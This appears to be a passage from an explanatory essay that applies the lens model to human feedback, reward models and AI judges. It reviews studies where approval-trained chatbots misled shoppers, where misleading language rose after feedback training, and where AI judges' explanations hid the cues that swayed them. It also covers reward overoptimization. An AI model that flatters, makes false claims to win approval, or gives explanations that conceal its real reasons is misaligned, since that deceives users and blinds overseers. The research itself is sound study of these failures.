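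In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured immediate approval and a concrete outcome for 200 people shopping in an artificial online store. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products' features only by asking a chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

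The outcome was what Liang and colleagues call true utility. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after simulated consequences.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
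|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would think the two chatbots equally good. The participants' achievement is the correlation between immediate ratings and utility within each group. Liang and colleagues report p-values of 0.47 for this correlation with the first chatbot and 0.0005 with the second. If each group supplied 100 ratings, the correlation is about 0.07 (positive or negative) for the first chatbot and about 0.34 for the second. So customers' immediate ratings were almost useless for predicting how well the first chatbot had served them, and only a little better for the second. If both correlations are positive, the difference between them is barely statistically significant.

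### Evidence about whole systems

Further studies compare approval with outcomes across systems or conversations, and do not give a lens statistic for individual responses. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers either no help or help from one of seven language models. Programmers accepted 5% of the automatic suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, 9% from the smaller CodeLlama-7b and 15% from GPT-3.5. Yet CodeLlama-34b, including its chat version, saved them an average of 64 seconds per task, while CodeLlama-7b added 10 seconds. GPT-3.5 saved them 78 seconds.

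The model whose suggestions programmers liked least was therefore nearly as useful as the one they liked most. But three models are too few to establish a correlation, and only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant. All three models are long out of date, but the findings about what affects approval may last longer. Programmers complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the context and that its chat version was slow, although the delay did not noticeably affect their performance.

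Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring long-run benefit in *Who's in Charge?*. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who had chosen to give feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

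Some users later regretted messages that the chatbot had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me". But the study measures the *potential* for harm, which an automated analysis inferred from the transcript. Nobody followed the users to see how their relationships turned out. The study shows that people approve of a worrying feature, which is cue utilization, but it does not measure that feature's validity.

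*Machine Bullshit (2025)* compares one model before and after training on feedback. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common. This paper, too, does not report the correlation between approval and outcome for individual responses.

| What people judged | Outcome | Lens quantity |
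|---|---|---|
| Arena responses of different lengths | Checked correctness, on other prompts | Utilization and validity of one cue |
| Answers with citations | None | Utilization of one cue |
| Flattering or critical advice | Willingness to make amends | Causal effects of one cue |
| Programs and reading answers | Tests, or untimed human judgments | Raters' achievement |
| A shopping chatbot | Suitability and price of the purchase | Raters' achievement |
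| Coding assistants | Time saved | Neither |
| Claude conversations | Potential harm, inferred from transcripts | Neither |

None of these studies regressed outcomes on a full list of cues, so none estimates $R_O$ or $G_{HO}$. They show that approval can be a poor guide to outcomes, but we have to infer the reason from each study's design.

### Wrong weights or too little information?

Better weights help raters who misuse the cues they see, but not raters whose visible cues have a low $R_O$. An analyst can tell these faults apart by calculating $R_O$ twice, first using only what raters could see in the time they had, then adding evidence they lacked, such as the result of a fact check. The invented figures below show how two kinds of task with the same achievement can need different fixes.

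| | Travel answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' achievement | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $R_O$ from what raters saw | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| $R_O$ with a fact check added | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training the raters of travel answers could raise their achievement by only about 0.05, because they are already close to the best that a weighted sum of those cues allows. To improve more than that, they need information the cues don't provide, such as a timetable. The raters of medical answers had most of the necessary information but used it poorly. $G_{HO}$ and $R_H$ would show whether they weighted it wrongly or applied good weights inconsistently.

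A common mistake is to calculate only the second value. An analyst with a search engine can record accuracy as a cue, find a high $R_O$, and then blame raters for ignoring something they could not see. The opposite mistake is to trust a low $R_O$ when the cue list omits something raters could see, as in the earlier example without the accuracy cue.

The shopping study is a fairly clear case of missing information. When the chatbot falsely told customers that a television had 8K resolution, nothing else on the screen could have corrected them. The first reading experiment gave the reward model the same problem. It saw a question, two possible answers and an argument, but no story, so $R_O$ for what it saw was probably close to zero. (Chandna and colleagues restored the story for the reward model and the language model at the same time, so their result does not show how much of the improvement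 came from each.)

Citations are harder to classify because a user can see a citation but has to open the page and read it to learn whether it supports the claim. The human evaluators in the reading task likewise had the whole passage but only three minutes. Whether a cue counts as available depends on how much time and effort the developer can reasonably ask for.

A randomized trial could separate the two faults more directly. Some raters would get better instructions about which features matter, others would get extra evidence, and a third group would get neither. If only the extra evidence improves achievement, the raters probably lacked information.

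### When the outcome measure is noisy

A low $R_O$ can also result from a noisy measure of the outcome, such as whether a user's houseplant survived.

Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the outcome measure, meaning the share of its variance that is not error. If the errors are random, they do not change the outcome's covariance with the raters' judgments or with the cues, but they do increase its variance. Both correlations therefore shrink by the same factor:

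$$r_{HO}^{\text{measured}} = r_{HO}\sqrt{\rho} \qquad\qquad R_O^{\text{measured}} = R_O\sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose raters are excellent, with $G_{HO}$ at 0.95, both $R_H$ and $R_O$ at 0.90, and no residual agreement. Their achievement is 0.77. If the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.40, the measured $R_O$ falls to 0.57 and measured achievement to 0.49. The drop comes from random errors in the outcome measure, which no evidence about the response could predict, but a developer might wrongly conclude that the raters are mediocre and need more evidence.

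In a large sample, noise in the outcome leaves $G_{HO}$ at 0.95, just as noise in raters' choices leaves $G_{MH}$ unchanged. The ratio of achievement to $R_O$ also stays at about 0.86. When the outcome is noisy, these two figures describe the raters better than achievement alone does.

Noise of this kind is common in measures of task success. In the study of coding assistants, tasks took 358 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 153 seconds, about twice the largest average time saving from any model, so one programmer's time on one task is a weak indicator of how good the help was. Yes-or-no outcomes can be noisy too. If half of all answers are correct and a checker mislabels 10% of them at random, every correlation with correctness shrinks by a fifth.

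A developer can estimate reliability by measuring some outcomes twice, for instance by having two fact-checkers work independently. An event such as a plant's death happens only once, but the developer can give the same answer to many users with the same problem and see how much their results vary. The developer can then correct for the noise by dividing the measured correlations by $\sqrt{\rho}$.

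This correction doesn't work if the errors depend on the cues. Suppose the checkers are more likely to pass an answer that sounds confident. Confidence will then appear to be a valid cue, and raters who share the checkers' weakness will appear to have good weights. More data won't help, because the errors consistently favor confident answers. A better safeguard is a second outcome measure with different weaknesses, such as an automated test alongside an expert's opinion.

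### Repairs for missing information

When the visible cues aren't informative enough, a developer can give raters more evidence. For programs, the developer could run many tests and show raters the results, so that they don't depend on the two or three tests they have time to write. For answers with citations, the interface could display the relevant passage next to each claim. Wen and colleagues mention other help, including written critiques, breaking a task into parts, and debates between language models, but note that researchers have rarely tested these methods on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

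Waiting before asking for the judgment, even briefly, may also help. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether suggestions that programmers had accepted were still in their code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Survival rates matched the order of the models' time savings better than acceptance rates did, and a developer can collect them automatically.

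Real consequences may take months to appear, and it would be unethical to let people act on bad medical advice just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. After each conversation, a language model acting as the customer makes a decision, another simulation generates the outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the chatbot. In their training experiments, the evaluator was also a language model.

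The method is meant to remove an incentive to raise false hopes. If *s* is the true state of affairs, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and *U* is the benefit of the customer's decision in that state, the two kinds of feedback approximate

$$\text{immediate} = E_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight} = E_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here *b* is what the customer believes after the chat, and *P* is the simulator's estimate, which may be wrong but does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot can increase the first quantity by making the customer too optimistic, but it can increase the second only by leading the customer to a better decision.

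The shopping results support the method in a setting where consequences are easy to simulate, because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't. Simulating what happens after advice about a marriage would require another uncertain judgment, and systematic errors in the simulator would become errors in the outcome measure. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulation.

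A developer can also leave raters out and train on the outcome. Wen and colleagues trained a comparison model this way, rewarding it for actual correctness. Its answers became more correct, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than those of the models trained on imitations of human judgment. In lens-model terms, the outcome replaces the raters' judgments as the reward model's criterion, so the weights raters give to cues and the information they lack can't affect the result.

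This works best when checking is easy enough to repeat for many thousands of responses, as it is with program tests. Random errors in the outcome largely average out in training, but the model will learn any systematic error. The outcome also has to include everything the developer wants. Tests can show that a program splits the bill correctly, but not whether its owner can understand and change it later, so a developer who cares about that still needs someone to judge it.

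## What have lens-model studies of language models found?

The studies in this section all concern general-purpose language models, and none includes a trained reward model. Developers often use a general-purpose model instead of raters or a reward model to judge responses. It follows written instructions, whereas a reward model has learned its weights from raters' choices, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

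### Cues weighted against their validity

Laubrock applied the lens model equation to language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The study compares six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models after *post-training*, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

The lens analysis used 300 German chat messages, each cut to 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239. The cues were 34 text properties, such as word length, sentence structure and readability. The judgment was how much more probable a model made the answer "AI" than "human". Laubrock needed this graded measure because many models gave nearly every text the same answer.

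The cues had a multiple correlation of 0.56 with authorship, or 0.40 on held-out messages, so the messages contained valid cues. Four of the five models below weighted these cues in the wrong direction after post-training.

| Model | Held-out *G* | AUC of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | 0.29 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, after the first stage | −0.57 | 0.30 |
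| OLMo 2 7B, after the first stage | +0.37 | 0.61 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that human messages tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI messages. (Laubrock reports d′, a measure from signal detection theory, and the AUCs in this section are the equivalent values.) Small samples tend to pull *G* toward zero, so they probably don't explain values this far below it. Qwen3 already had a *G* of −0.53 before post-training, but the other base models had values between −0.28 and −0.04.

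The AI messages had more verbs and adverbs, a more varied vocabulary and longer sentences than the students' messages. The post-trained models with negative values mostly treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI. Laubrock suggests that these models had learned a stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, which no longer fits chatbots told to sound like a friend in a group chat. This explanation could not be tested with the data.

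The same weights might have worked on other texts, because the ecological validity of formality as a cue depends on the kind of text. On a simple formality score, the AI texts were less formal than the human ones in the chat messages and in a set of newspaper articles, but more formal in a set of textbook summaries. A judge who always takes formality as a sign of AI would therefore do well on the summaries and badly on the chats.

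Laubrock repeated the analysis on 1,600 hotel reviews, half written by guests and half by crowdworkers who had never stayed at the hotel. In the 15-cue analysis, post-training lowered *G* from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. After post-training, all the models classified long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no validity (0.03). Their classifications did not depend on first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (−0.33).

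The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an AUC of only 0.63, despite a *G* of 0.83. The base models' answers depended mostly on whether a review was positive or negative, which accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance. Laubrock had centered the cues within positive and negative reviews, so this dependence did not affect *G*. A high *G* can therefore describe a small part of a judgment that depends mainly on something else.

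### The inner lens

When a person fails to use a valid cue, an analyst cannot easily tell whether the person missed it or noticed it but gave it no weight. Researchers can record a language model's internal activations, so Laubrock divides the judge's side of the diagram into two lenses. The first covers how the model encodes the text's cues in its activations, and the second covers how it turns those activations into an answer.

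To test the first lens, Laubrock trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict authorship from the models' activations. Their median AUC on held-out texts was 0.83 for the chat messages, 0.97 for the newspaper articles and above 0.99 for the textbook summaries. The AUC of the models' own answers was mostly close to chance (0.5) or below it, so the activations contained evidence of authorship that the answers did not reflect. This evidence was ordinary, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.89 on the chats.

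A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Laubrock also copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Halfway through the network, copying the activations at the text made no difference to how well the models judged the textbook summaries. Copying those at the question and answer prompt after the text transferred the whole difference between the versions. So by that point, the versions differed in how they used information from the text to produce an answer. In earlier layers, the activations at the text also mattered in one of the two models.

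Post-training can improve the second lens as well as worsen it. Laubrock asked Apertus whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A probe on the base model separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's answers had an AUC of 0.27. After the first stage of post-training, the answers also separated them perfectly. But on authorship, the final version did worse than the base model in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt.

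The training data may explain the difference. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Most of the changes occurred during this fine-tuning, the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers. The later stages, which use preferences, usually added little. These results are therefore poor evidence that raters' preferences distort a model's weights.

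### Correct labels, wrong weights

Laubrock tested the effect of training data directly by fine-tuning three versions of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles labeled "human" or "AI". The labels were correct for the first version, random for the second, and based on the stereotype that formal text comes from an AI for the third. The table shows the AUC of each version's answers.

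| Test texts | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from the same source | above 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Local newspaper articles | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Chat messages | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook summaries but made them worse on chats. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before, so the model had not lost the information. It was judging chats by what distinguishes AI-written news. Its answers to individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained to recognize AI-written news, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels.

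Similarly, a reward model trained only on recipes, where longer ones tend to be more complete, might favor padded answers about train times. The fault would show up only if someone measured the outcome on questions about train times.

Examples in the prompt can also help, without any training. When Laubrock put 16 labeled texts before the text to be judged, the answers on chats reliably improved for 8 of 11 model versions, but two examples hardly helped.

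These models all have only 4 to 12 billion parameters. In pilot work on the chat messages, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt. Those of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90. Larger models may therefore be less likely to weight cues backwards. People in a separate experiment had an AUC of 0.82.

### Copying a court and a bank

Weller and Barkett compare language models with an institution rather than with a known truth. Their first criterion is 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The court found a violation in half of them. For each of ten language models, they compute the cosine between the model's regression weights and the court's.

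The cosine ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and it did not follow the models' prices or general benchmark scores. Across the ten models, each tested under three sets of instructions, it correlated at 0.85 with how often the model reached the court's decision. This correlation is partly built into the lens model equation, which implies that two judges who weight the cues more alike will agree more often, unless their predictability or residual agreement offsets the gain. The 30 points are also repeated measurements of only ten models, so they are not independent.

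In one set of instructions, the researchers told the models which cues the court weighted strongly, moderately or weakly. This resembles the task information that helped people in Karelaia and Hogarth's review. The cosine rose for eight of the ten models, significantly for three, including a gain of 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano. In another set, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.76, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started close to the court, lost 0.35.

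The second criterion came from a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad risks. Five models had cosines between −0.25 and 0.06 and classified 44% to 54% of applicants correctly in a balanced sample, where guessing would score 50%. A regression on the same cues classified 71.5% correctly. The cues predicted the five models' decisions very well (AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94), so the models were applying the wrong weights consistently, like Ana in the earlier table of invented raters.

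The correlation between cosine and accuracy was 0.77 here, but it fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. The cosine also did not reflect a large difference in leniency. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, although both had cosines near zero and similar accuracy.

A higher cosine would not necessarily have been better. In the weights fitted to the bank's labels, applicants' sex and marital status counted about as much as their length of employment, and whether they were foreign workers also counted. Weller and Barkett argue that a model that matched these weights perfectly could be reproducing discrimination. They propose using the comparison to calibrate a model when the institution's policy is legitimate, and to audit the policy when it is not.

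When told the bank's weights, the models relied more on financial cues such as the applicant's checking account. They gave sex and marital status no more weight than before, and four of the five models gave foreign-worker status less. The models may have been trained not to use such attributes, or they may be poor at adopting an unfamiliar policy. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A model that gives sex a low weight may still be unfair if it uses a correlated cue, such as housing, instead.

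The interpretation depends on what the labels record. Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's past decisions. If they instead record whether borrowers repaid, the regression estimates ecological validity. The weight on foreign-worker status then describes a pattern among borrowers, which a lender might still have no right to use.

A reward model that copies raters' dislike of a regional dialect raises the same problem, unless the raters' choices define what a good answer is.

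### When the cosine and *G* disagree

The earlier recipe example had a cosine of zero and a *G* of 0.9. The opposite can happen too. Suppose two judges score answers by the number of words and the number of sentences, which correlate at 0.9. With both cues in standard units, the first judge's weights are 1 and −0.7, and the second's are 0.7 and −1. The cosine is

$$\frac{(1)(0.7) + (-0.7)(-1)}{1 + 0.49} = 0.94$$

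*G* also takes the correlation between the cues into account:

$$G = \frac{1.4 - 0.9 \times 1.49}{1.49 - 0.9 \times 1.4} = 0.26$$

Both judges give higher scores to answers with long sentences, which is why their weights look alike. But the first gives higher scores to long answers and the second to short ones. Answers differ much more in total length than in sentence length, so the two judges often rank the same answers differently.

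*G* is the better guide to whether two judges would rank a given set of responses alike. The weights matter more in an audit, because *G* can be high when a bank relies on an applicant's sex and a model relies on a close substitute. The weights also give some idea of what would happen if the cues were no longer correlated. However, the cosine between the two sets of weights depends on the choice of columns. Splitting housing into several yes-or-no columns changes its share of the weights, even if the predictions stay almost the same.

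### Recognizing a cue without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested a distinction close to the inner lens without looking inside the models. They wrote 500 scenarios with conflicting reports. In one test, two sources disagree, and one was right in seven of its last eight reports while the other was right in four. They asked 13 models which source had the better record. In separate requests, they asked the models which claim to support, then swapped the two records and asked again. The table shows how far the swap shifted the models' choices toward the source that now had the better record.

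| Model | Identified the better source | Shift in choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

These shifts measure cue utilization. The test cannot measure achievement because the conflicts have no verified answer, but the sources' records suggest how valid the cue is. If the sources make independent errors at these rates and exactly one is right, the more reliable source will be right seven times out of eight. Qwen3.8-27B did not use this strong cue, although it recognized it.

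Other cues had more influence on some models. Whether reports came from independent evidence had a 70-point effect on GPT-5.4's choices, and the order of the reports in the prompt had a 44-point effect on Qwen3.5-27B's. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, the effect of swapping the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. Organizing the facts in a ledger and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The same changes had almost no effect on how a smaller Qwen model used the records.

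A judge's explanations don't reliably reveal which cues it used. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They attached a made-up label to each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it had the recent label than the old one, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. Qwen3-235B favored stories by supposedly educated authors by 74 percentage points and mentioned education in 13% of its explanations. Labels for the author's gender had little effect.

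The shifts are net differences, so more verdicts may have changed than the figures show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Relying on a label is not always a mistake, since an old answer to a scientific question may well be out of date. Either way, a judge's failure to mention the label is a problem for a developer who checks the judge by reading its explanations.

The six judges are old models, but newer ones are not clearly more resistant to irrelevant changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias in judges. Across these tests, the median 2026 language model changed an average of 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

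### Simulated survey respondents

Developers can also use language models to simulate the people whose opinions they want. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in a European survey and described by 31 of that person's attributes, such as age, country and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions in the role of each person. Suchecki and Florès interpret the results through the lens model, treating each attribute as a cue. The participants' real answers show how valid the cue is, and the simulated answers show how the language models use it.

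| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in answers that the attributes predict | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Correlation with the average answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The attributes largely determine the models' answers but predict a real person's much less well. $R_O$ is 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), so no weighted sum of the attributes could have predicted individuals' answers well. We can roughly estimate *G* by taking each model's correlation with the average answer for a profile, which corresponds to $G R_M$, and dividing it by $R_M$. This gives about 0.71 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini, so the models' weights were only a moderate match for the weights that best predict people's answers.

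Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly did not reproduce the individual variation missing from its answers. The variation between its repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the attributes leave unexplained. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. This resembles the cue substitution Brunswik described.

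A developer who replaces a varied panel of raters with simulated ones could make a similar mistake. Simulated raters might reproduce the average difference between groups, such as older and younger people, while leaving out most of the disagreement within each group. A reward model could predict their choices more easily, but its higher agreement rate would not mean that it represented people better.

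The size of the effect may differ between survey answers and ratings of chatbot responses. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* ran a test closer to rating, replacing one human annotator at a time with a language model to see whether agreement within the group changed. It found the model statistically equivalent to a person on film ratings but could not establish equivalence for judgments of political claims. Because the test compares only agreement, a model could pass it while using different cues from the person it replaced.

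### What carries over to a reward model

| Study | Outcome | Human judgments | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laubrock | Known authorship, truth or genuineness | Only in a separate experiment | No |
| Weller and Barkett | None apart from the institution's decisions | Yes, those decisions | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only where a record settles the conflict | No | No |
| Suchecki and Florès | The matched person's answer | Yes, the same answers | No |
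| Marioriyad and colleagues | None | No | No |

Some of these findings depend on giving the judge instructions. Rewording the question, adding a rule or putting examples in the prompt can immediately change how much weight a general-purpose judge gives each cue. An ordinary reward model receives only a prompt and a response, so changing its cue weights usually takes more training. It also gives no explanation that a developer could compare with its behavior.

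The lack of training examples is also less of a concern for a reward model, which has learned from thousands of choices of the kind it will have to predict. Laubrock's models had probably seen few, if any, examples of the authorship question. It would therefore be surprising if a reward model used its own activations in the wrong direction on familiar responses, though this is more plausible on unfamiliar ones, as the training on news showed.

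The inner lens should also apply to reward models, because a reward model is built on a language model and usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the final activations. In the invented example of the three cues, the reward model gave accuracy less weight than its raters did. A developer could train a probe on the reward model's activations to predict the accuracy of new responses. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain information about accuracy that the score underused, and training on more pairs that separate accuracy from length might help. If the probe failed, the reward model might need a stronger base model or the results of a fact check.

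Checking a language model's cue ratings against people's matters more for some cues than for others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' and people's ratings of 300 responses. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a response was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. The researchers chose responses that covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise such correlations. A regression that relies on a language model to measure deference could therefore badly misjudge how much weight raters or a reward model give it, and deference is close to the sycophancy that developers most want to detect.

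## Does the diagnosis hold once a model is trained on the reward?

Training on a reward model changes the responses it later scores, because high-scoring kinds of response become more common. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model's error "decision-dependent", since training changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model can predict preferences well on the original responses and still lead to bad behavior on the new ones.

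Brunswik's 1952 diagram included a feedback arrow. Kaufmann and colleagues quote his explanation that lens patterns tend to "reflect back" on the person's future state. In preference learning, feedback also reaches the other side of the lens and changes the cues.

### Which responses are representative?

Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called *representative design*. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe it as drawing cases at random from the environment, or creating cases that preserve the environment's properties. Brunswik used random sampling when he had a student stopped at random moments in her day. In the laboratory, researchers usually use systematic design instead, varying a few features and holding the rest constant, for example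 by rewriting an answer to change only its length.

Hammond (1998) writes in *Representative Design* that the method rests on a rule that researchers may generalize only to the kinds of circumstances they have sampled. According to *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005), failing to sample situations properly has led to notable experimental failures in psychology. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies citing Brunswik still do not use representative design.

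Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006) ask in a chapter title, *Which world should be represented in representative design?* In preference learning, the answer depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Representative responses |
|---|---|
| Did the reward model copy its raters? | Responses like those the raters compared, often from the starting model |
| What will training make more common next? | Several responses per prompt from the current model |
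| Does selection by reward score work? | All the candidates, including those the system rejects |
| Does the finished chatbot help people? | Its answers to real users' prompts |

An analysis of the original preference data addresses the first question well. Developers usually care more about the last one.

### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose the chatbot in the invented example writes 16 answers to every prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward score. Suppose also that the example's correlations hold among answers to the same prompt, and that all the variables are jointly normal, which makes every relationship a straight line with normal scatter around it. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77. Any other variable *X* then rises, on average, by

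$$1.77 \times r_{MX}$$

standard deviations, where $r_{MX}$ is its correlation with the reward score.

| Variable | Correlation with reward score | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 1 | 1.77 |
| Length | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Raters' scores | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Outcome | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Part of the reward score that the cues do not explain | 0.68 | 1.20 |

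Length rises five times as much as the outcome. The unexplained part of the reward score rises even more than length, and the analyst has not identified what it contains. This rise does not reduce the outcome in this example because $C_{MO}$ is zero. If $C_{MO}$ were −0.2, perhaps because the reward model scores responses higher when they falsely claim to have checked a source, the gain in the outcome would shrink from 0.21 to 0.03.

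Under joint normality, the repairs rank in the same order by benefit as they did earlier by correlation. Replacing the reward model with the three-cue formula would raise the gain to 0.29, copying the raters' weights correctly would raise it to 0.40, and giving the raters ideal weights would raise it to 0.72.

Among the winning answers alone, whose scores vary little, the correlation between score and outcome is only about 0.07.

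### How the outcome can fall

In the jointly normal case, choosing from more answers always helps, if only a little. This changes if the effect of length is curved. Suppose that very short and very long answers both help users less, so that the outcome loses

$$0.3\,(L^2 - 1)$$

where *L* is length in standard deviations from its average. (The outcome also has less random noise than before, which keeps its variance at one.) Among the original answers, this loss averages zero and does not correlate with length. All the weights and correlations in the three lens equations therefore stay exactly as they were, but selection now has a different effect.

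| Answers to choose from | Rise in reward score | Change in outcome, straight lines | Change in outcome, curved effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| 8 | 1.42 | +0.17 | +0.02 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.21 | −0.05 |
| 64 | 2.34 | +0.28 | −0.23 |

When the system chooses among 16 answers, users are worse off than if it had picked one at random. An analyst could have discovered the problem by adding squared length to the outcome regression. But if the harm began only at lengths the starting model never produces, an analyst could not detect it from that model's answers.

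### Overoptimization and gold reward models

*Overoptimization* occurs when the reward score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stops improving or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimizing a fixed reward model improves true quality only at first, after which quality often begins to decline.

Measuring the decline with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold score changed.

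The gold score first rose and then fell, both with selection and with reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's), the gold score closely followed

$$\text{selection: } d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. The researchers chose the formula for selection using results from up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labeled pairs were barely better than guessing.

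Gao and colleagues prove that if the gold score is normally distributed and the reward score equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score must keep rising with the reward score, so such noise cannot explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, but extra length eventually stops helping.

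A gold reward model makes the lens equations easy to compute because nobody has to rate answers or check facts. The gold score replaces the outcome, the simulated labels replace the raters' choices, and an analyst can score as many responses as needed at any stage of training.

The saving depends on a strong assumption about people, because the simulated rater in Gao and colleagues' design always prefers the response with the higher gold score. The experiment can therefore reveal faults in the reward model but not in the raters, as with a panel whose decision defines what is good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture the gap between labels and what people want. To simulate all three faults, a researcher could use one gold model for the outcome and another for the raters, giving the second model different weights, fewer cues and some noise.

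### The same accuracy, opposite habits

Newer experiments show which cues training amplifies. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two gold reward models built on different families of language model. They trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, then calculated how much of the gain in reward score had no matching gain in gold score:

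$$\text{unmatched share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in reward score}}$$

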